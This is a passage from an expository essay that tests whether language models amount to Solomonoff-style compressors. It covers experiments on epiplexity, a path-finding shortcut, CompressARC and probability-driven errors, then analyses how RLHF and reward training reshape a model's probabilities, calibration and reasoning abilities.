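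4. Lowering the model's loss shortens the arithmetic code, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x).
5. Divide M̄ for the text with one more token by M̄ for the text without it. The result is approximately the model's own probability for that token, times a factor that is the same for every token and so cancels out.

The second step removes the model's size from the calculation. On a machine without Chinchilla 70B built in, each program would need another 140 gigabytes, or about 1.1 trillion bits. The theory treats this extra length as a constant, but it is far larger than the code for any ordinary document. With the model's size removed, log loss is the only property of the model that affects M̄(x).

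The last step also works for any other predictor. If we built gzip's predictions into the machine, the same division would return gzip's probabilities, and improving gzip would raise its M̄(x) too. So the construction can't show that a language model has learned to reason.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) objects that M̄(x) can rise without getting close to M(x). It notes that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that the two are close. The digits of π show how large the gap can be. A model that can't calculate them needs about 3.3 million bits to encode a million digits, while a program of perhaps a few thousand bits can print them all. The model could improve a great deal on ordinary text without narrowing that gap.

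Wan and Mei also predicted that the most useful worked examples in a prompt should be those on which the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They tested this with four models on spam detection, emotion recognition and news classification. Low-confidence examples beat high-confidence ones in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.1 and 13.5 percentage points. But we might also expect people to learn more from examples they get wrong, and the test does not depend on the length of a program. The comparison also does not show whether low-confidence examples are better than randomly chosen ones.

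### Testing the guarantee

Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, for the guarantee itself. They listed 177,591 simple programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and had the models predict such sequences digit by digit. They compared the models with the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A weighted mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of 10% uses at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits more than the code does on any sequence.

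After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

The limit of 3.32 bits follows from the chosen weight of 10%, whereas in Solomonoff induction the weight depends on the length of a program for the frequency-counting code. If that program takes more than 128 bits, even the worst model's deficit after 24 digits is within the resulting limit. The steady growth of the deficits is better evidence, because deficits that kept growing this way would eventually exceed any fixed limit. Some of the loss came from the models giving probability to tokens other than the three digits, which has little to do with how they weigh programs.

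A smaller experiment distinguished compressing a sequence well from finding the rule behind it. Zenil and colleagues gave several methods the first 16 bits of each of 48 ambiguous sequences and had them predict the next 64.

| Method | Next 64 bits correct, % | Rules recovered exactly, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer trained on the 16 bits | 54.4 | 0 |
| Context-tree weighting, a statistical compressor | 53.8 | 2.1 |
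| All rules that fit, weighted by shortness | 65.4 | 10.4 |
| All rules that fit, weighted equally | 74.8 | 16.7 |

The statistical compressor had a far lower log loss than the transformer (0.81 against 6.89) but predicted the continuation no better. Methods that searched a list of possible rules predicted it better, though having the list gave them a large advantage. Favouring short rules made the predictions worse than treating all the rules equally. The sequences were deliberately ambiguous, so this result may not hold elsewhere, but it is a problem for the view that induction succeeds because it prefers short programs.

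### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Sutskever's detective story is a better argument that models learn to reason than the first premise suggests. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that the story's author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues. The reader has to infer the murderer from those clues, so a model might learn to make inferences that the author never made.

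The researchers demonstrated this with sequences built from eight symbols. A random table gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and a program used it to generate 512 symbols. The researchers gave the model the table with some entries missing. To predict well, the model had to look up the probabilities in the table and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the best possible loss for a model that does both, although the program that generated the sequence never estimated anything.

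In a harder version, the program scrambled a string of bits, and the model saw only some of the original bits. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if the model had to try every combination. Training on prediction can therefore teach a model to make inferences, but some problems would take more computation than is feasible.

### Short programs that no practical learner finds

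A pseudorandom generator, like the hash function in Krestnikov's experiment, is a short program whose output looks random to a model. It turns a short random seed into a long string. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, a program of perhaps a few thousand bits can reproduce the whole output. But if the generator is secure, no efficient method that lacks the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

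*From Entropy to Epiplexity* replaces Kolmogorov complexity with two quantities. Both are defined using the probability model that gives the smallest expected description length among all models that run within a time limit. The bits needed to describe that model are the epiplexity of the data, which is the structure a learner with limited computation can extract. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that learner. The researchers proved that nearly all the output of a secure pseudorandom generator counts as random and almost none as structure. The proof averages over all seeds, so the model can't have the right seed built in.

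They measured both quantities on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any such rule. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

| Rule | What still looked random | Structure learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Little | Little |
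| 30 | Nearly everything | Almost none |
| 54 | A moderate amount | A lot |

The three generating programs are almost identical in length, so the length of the shortest program can't explain why the results were so different.

The amount of computation also affects which solution is best. In another experiment with rule 54, one network predicted the final row directly and another worked through intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct network compressed the data better, probably by learning many patterns that let it skip steps. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the estimated length of the best model dropped. This suggests that a short, general procedure may help a model only if the model has enough computation to carry out the steps.

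### How little reasoning changes the total

Suppose a 1,000-token document takes 2,000 bits to encode, and one answer in it depends on an inference. A model that makes the inference gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, and a model that doesn't gives it 10%. The second model therefore needs log₂ 8 = 3 more bits to encode the answer, or 0.15% of the total. It could make up the difference by saving 0.003 bits per token, for example by predicting punctuation slightly better. The two models would then have the same code length, although the first is eight times as likely to give the correct answer.

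Training can still favor reasoning, because the savings add up over many documents and a model that gives the right answer a low probability gets a strong correction at that token. If a reasoning procedure took 10 million bits to describe and saved 3 bits per document, it would shorten the total description after about 3.3 million documents, which is a small number for language-model training. But this calculation assumes that training can find the procedure, and training may first find something easier that saves most of the same bits.

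### A shortcut in a path-finding task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task in which this happens. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point. The prompt lists all the links between neighbouring points in random order, then names the start and the goal. The model has to write out the path from one to the other.

Suppose that five paths start at point 7, the goal is point 60, and the correct answer is 7, 31, 84, 12, 60. Ordinary training goes wrong as follows:

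1. When the model learns to predict 84, it can already see the correct previous point, 31. It only has to find the link that leads away from 31 and copy its other end. The same trick gives 12 and 60.
2. The trick doesn't work for 31, because five links lead away from 7. To choose the right one, the model has to trace the path back from 60 before writing anything.
3. Once the model has learned to copy the later points, only the first one can teach it to plan. A procedure that gets all but one of the backward steps right still gives the wrong point, so training gets no sign that it is nearly correct.

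Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 examples. The networks fitted their training examples perfectly, but on new ones they did no better than choosing a path at random, which is about 20% correct with five paths. To confirm that the networks were copying, the researchers gave them the first point on a path that didn't lead to the goal. The networks nearly always followed that path to its end.

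The shortcut compresses very well. If there are 100 possible labels for each point, a model that gives every label equal probability needs 4 · log₂ 100 = 26.6 bits for the four points after the start. A model that guesses the first of these and copies the rest needs only log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. This achieves 91% of the possible reduction without any planning.

When the researchers had the networks write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even small networks learned the task. The prompt determines the path in either direction, so a model that can solve the task needs no bits to encode it. The shortest code is therefore equally short in both directions, but ordinary training found it only for the backward one. In some of the easier versions, networks also learned to write the path forwards when the researchers hid the earlier points during training, which left nothing to copy. Those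 networks could represent the solution, so the obstacle had been the training method.

This is a counterexample to the premise that training pushes models towards the shortest code. It doesn't show that language models can't plan, because the task is artificial, the largest network tested was GPT-2 Large, and a model that wrote out the path backwards before answering would avoid the problem.

### Solving puzzles by minimizing description length

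The best positive evidence comes from CompressARC, a system that doesn't predict text. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built it to solve the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, and describe it in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

CompressARC starts from a randomly initialized network with 76,000 parameters and trains it on a single puzzle. The network turns a set of numbers, z, into a complete puzzle, including the missing answer. Training adjusts z and the network to minimize

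bits to specify z + bits to correct the network's version of the known grids

This total doesn't include the missing grid, so the network can fill it in any way. Liao and Gu are betting that the shortest description of the known grids will also produce the right answer.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the benchmark's training puzzles with two guesses per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition organizers' report, gives the same 20% and a running time of about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75%.

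CompressARC's short description of one puzzle captured the puzzle's structure. The solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. Of the 18 parts of z, 14 ended up holding no information. The other four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which a person would need to state the rule. In some repeat runs, one of these four parts also lost its information, and CompressARC then usually failed.

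It is harder to say how much of the success is due to compression. Liao and Gu "heavily engineered" the network, using the training puzzles as a guide, to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike and to include operations suited to grids. They argue that the design can be long because all the puzzles share it, but it also contains much of the knowledge needed to solve them. The quantity that CompressARC minimizes has no term for the network's weights, so it isn't the full description length. The image network also differed from CompressARC in both design and objective. Training CompressARC's network without the term for z would show how much that term contributes.

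### Predicting errors from probability

Log loss and the training text can already explain some errors in reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the fact that developers train models to predict internet text. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is probable as a piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability shouldn't matter. These are some of their results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time:

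| Task | Condition | Correct, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a simple cipher | Probable answer | 51 |
| | Improbable answer | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer | 97 |
| | Improbable answer | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42 |
| | Rare variant | 23 |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Probable input | 21 |
| | Improbable input | 11 |

A short code means a high probability, so saying that GPT-4 did better when the answer had a short code would only restate the first two results.

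A claim about the shortest program would explain results on shift ciphers less well. These ciphers move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Programs for shifts of 12 and 13 differ by one number, so they are about equally long, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it wrongly produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A defender could reply that a model with limited data will first learn the procedure it uses most. That is reasonable, but the explanation then depends on how common the task is, as McCoy and colleagues' does.

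### What description length predicts about reasoning

The compression account can go beyond log loss by predicting when a model with a higher loss will reason better. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports such a case. The researchers trained models on chess games, placing the final position either after the moves or before them. Both orders contain the same information, but working out the moves from the position is harder. Models trained with the position first had a higher loss but, by the researchers' estimate, learned more structure. After further training, these models solved chess puzzles as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

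Epiplexity predicted this result, while comparing losses would have predicted the opposite. But a simpler explanation is that both later tasks begin with a position, and only the position-first models had been trained to predict what goes with a given position. The researchers say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

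Description length also predicts when a model will learn a procedure instead of memorizing answers. There are 405,450 pairs of three-digit numbers to multiply, ignoring order. Each product takes up to 20 bits, so storing all of them takes about 8 million bits, and storing 1,000 takes about 20,000. If a multiplication procedure takes 100,000 bits, it is longer than a list of 1,000 answers but shorter than a list of more than about 5,000.

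On the compression account, adding new multiplication problems should lead a model to learn the procedure, because each one lengthens the list of answers it would otherwise memorize. Repeating the same 1,000 problems a hundred times would lower the loss without lengthening that list, so it shouldn't have this effect. Researchers could check this by varying the number of different problems while keeping the number of training steps and the final training loss the same, then testing the models on new multiplications. Many theories of learning predict that variety helps, so the compression account would have to predict how many different problems are needed, from a measurement of the procedure's length made before the experiment.

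## Behaviour produced by later training

The compression account starts from a model that developers trained only to predict text, but few people use such a model directly. If you ask a base model for the capital of France, it may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Developers turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model through post-training, which can use three kinds of material:

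- Demonstrations: the model learns to predict examples of good replies.
- Preferences: people choose the better of two replies, and training makes replies of the preferred kind more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's choices and supplies a score, the reward.
- Checkable rewards: the model attempts a problem, and a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

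All three change the parameters that already hold what the model learned from text, so, as Lin points out, post-training isn't a filter that someone could later remove. The compression account extends easily to demonstrations, because training on them still minimizes log loss and so shortens the code for the demonstrated replies. With rewards, the model writes its own replies and training favours the ones that score well, so there is no given text for it to compress.

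### Prediction and calibration after post-training

Huang and colleagues tested only base models. They write that post-trained models "are no longer general-purpose compressors" because they model replies to queries rather than arbitrary text.

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured the change on nine collections of text. RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo consistently had a higher loss than their base models, even after the researchers trained both versions further on the same kind of text. The RLHF versions were worse even at predicting conversations with assistants, so the reason Huang and colleagues give can't be the whole explanation. These models are old, and the gap may differ in current ones.

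The RLHF models were much better than the base models at predicting their own output. An RLHF model gave its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text it had generated itself, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Its replies also resembled one another, and when Li and colleagues generated 100 replies to the same prompt, about a quarter of them, on average, shared a string roughly a sentence long.

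Post-training also tends to damage calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration can worsen even as accuracy improves.

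Much like Kalai and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the base models are calibrated because correcting a mismatch between confidence and accuracy would lower the log loss. They expect this only if the model can work out how confident it is before it starts to write. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering were poorly calibrated too. This is consistent with the theory, because it is hard to know where a line of reasoning will lead before following it. Some of the miscalibration of reasoning models may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the reward.

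Demonstrations alone may do similar damage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could make random choices with specified probabilities, and measured the share of probability they misplaced, from 0 to 1. On average, the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B misplaced 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 more than their base models, which weren't reliable either. Mistral's public description mentions demonstrations but no RLHF. Further training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining, did about as well as the base model it started from.

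### The reward objective and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual objective for training with rewards. Let q₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives to a reply x, q(x) the new probability, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

average reward − β · Σ q(x) · ln (q(x) / q₀(x))

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the starting model, this time with natural logarithms. It penalizes moving away from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the new model would do best by giving all the probability to the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarization and other tasks in which models trained for reward alone became less fluent and more repetitive.

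With the penalty, the optimum is

q(x) = q₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If we rewrite the objective in terms of this distribution, it becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence between the model and the distribution. The first term is a constant, and the divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

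Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer keeps its weight of 0.9, and the second gets a weight of 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing both by their sum, 1.64, gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

| Model | Probability of second answer | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
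| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimum | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always gives the second answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

The best model under this objective still gives the unrewarded answer more than half the time, because shifting further toward the rewarded answer would increase the penalty more than the reward. If β were 0.1, it would give the rewarded answer more than 99.9% of the time.

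Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. In the example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the first answer. The evidence favours the second by a factor of 7.4, so the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1. They also raise a version of the restatement objection to the method's usual name, writing that calling it reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". They argue that maximizing reward without the penalty fails, while some methods that minimize a divergence work well although they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

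The Bayesian reading gives a good reason for the penalty, but it describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain the observation that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

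### Two ways to extend the compression account

Since a probability is also a code length, we can rewrite the optimum in bits:

new code length = old code length − r(x) / (β ln 2) + log₂ Z

In the example, the reward takes 2.9 bits off the code for the second answer, and log₂ Z adds 0.7 bits to the code for each answer. The old code length comes from the training text, but the developers choose the reward. If they had rewarded the first answer instead, the probability of the second would have fallen to 1.5%, even with the same training text and starting model.

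A supporter of the compression account then has to say which text the new model compresses. If the starting model's probabilities match the training text, these are the average numbers of bits per answer:

| Source of the answers | Starting model's code | New model's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| New model | 1.58 | 0.99 |

Every probability distribution is an optimal code for its own samples, because the cross-entropy H(P, Q) is lowest when Q equals P. Even a model that replied "banana" to every question would compress its own output to nothing. The claim that the new model is an optimal code for its own answers therefore rules out no behaviour and fails the second of the four tests. The RLHF models' low loss on their own text is more informative, because a model's output does not have to be that predictable.

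The other option is to measure compression only on the training text. The claim then has some content, but the new model compresses that text less well than the old one, and the account leaves out everything that the reward added. "It minimizes next-token loss" and the critic's "it only predicts the next token" have the same gap. Both describe a model's initial training and leave out the reward that made the second answer more than four times as probable.

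The difference between 1.58 and 0.99 is more promising. It is the divergence in bits, or how many extra bits the starting model needs to encode the new model's answers, and the starting model's log loss doesn't determine it. But it measures only how far the reward moved the model. To predict the direction, we would still need to know what the developers rewarded.

### What pretraining and reward each contribute

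The omission matters most for abilities that go beyond the training text. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its models of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly improving on a standard approximation is intractable. The proof has a certificate from Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code". By "code" she meant a mathematical construction, not a way of compressing text. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

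Predicting human text well may not be enough to produce correct proofs. Before October, any document announcing a full proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was almost certainly wrong, so an accurate predictor would have continued it with a flawed proof. Something had to make correct proofs more probable than typical ones. Training with checkable rewards could do that, but long reasoning and repeated checking could also contribute. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but it doesn't describe how it trained the model.

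Smaller experiments can separate the effects of pretraining from those of reward training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games between people, then on sample lines of play. Finally, they rewarded the models for solving chess puzzles, but only when every move was correct. For a given amount of reward training, models with a lower loss on the human games solved more puzzles. Models trained on more games also improved faster. The researchers saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

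This supports the view that predicting text well is the foundation of later abilities, though the predictor is again log loss. Reward training also has an effect of its own. When Shen and colleagues gave one pretrained model more reward training, it solved more puzzles on the first attempt. Its pretraining loss could not account for the change, because the pretrained model was the same. For their model with 20 million parameters, the share of computation best spent on reward training rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

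Researchers disagree about whether reward training creates abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models could match or beat their reward-trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16, so a model can have an ability even if it scores low on the first attempt. However, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reward training combined existing skills into new ones.

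Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to make correct moves that it had almost never made before, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. For the larger models, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts hardly improved.

Other results fit the view that reward mainly selects from what a model can already write. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that, as reward training went on, models increasingly produced solutions that were already highly probable under the base model. The varied solutions the base model originally produced became less probable, whether right or wrong.

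*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows why selection can still matter a great deal. Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems, only 5% of which had long worked solutions. A model that minimizes log loss on this mixture should write a long solution about 5% of the time, since matching the frequencies gives the shortest code. Continued training on the mixture improved accuracy, but only up to a point. Training with rewards then made long solutions more probable, until the model consistently wrote correct ones.

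*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes such training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. Taken literally, this description rules out very little. A base model gives every token some probability, so it gives some probability to every possible proof, including any proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Small changes in token probability also compound over a long text. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token solution 2% more probable, the whole solution becomes about 400 million times as probable.

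To say that an ability came from pretraining, we need to know roughly how many attempts the base model would have needed. For a proof, that number depends on the total probability of all the correct proofs. We can't work this out from the code length of one finished proof, because many of its bits encode the wording, and other proofs would also have been correct. Researchers can estimate the total probability by sampling from the base model if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but not if only one in a trillion does.
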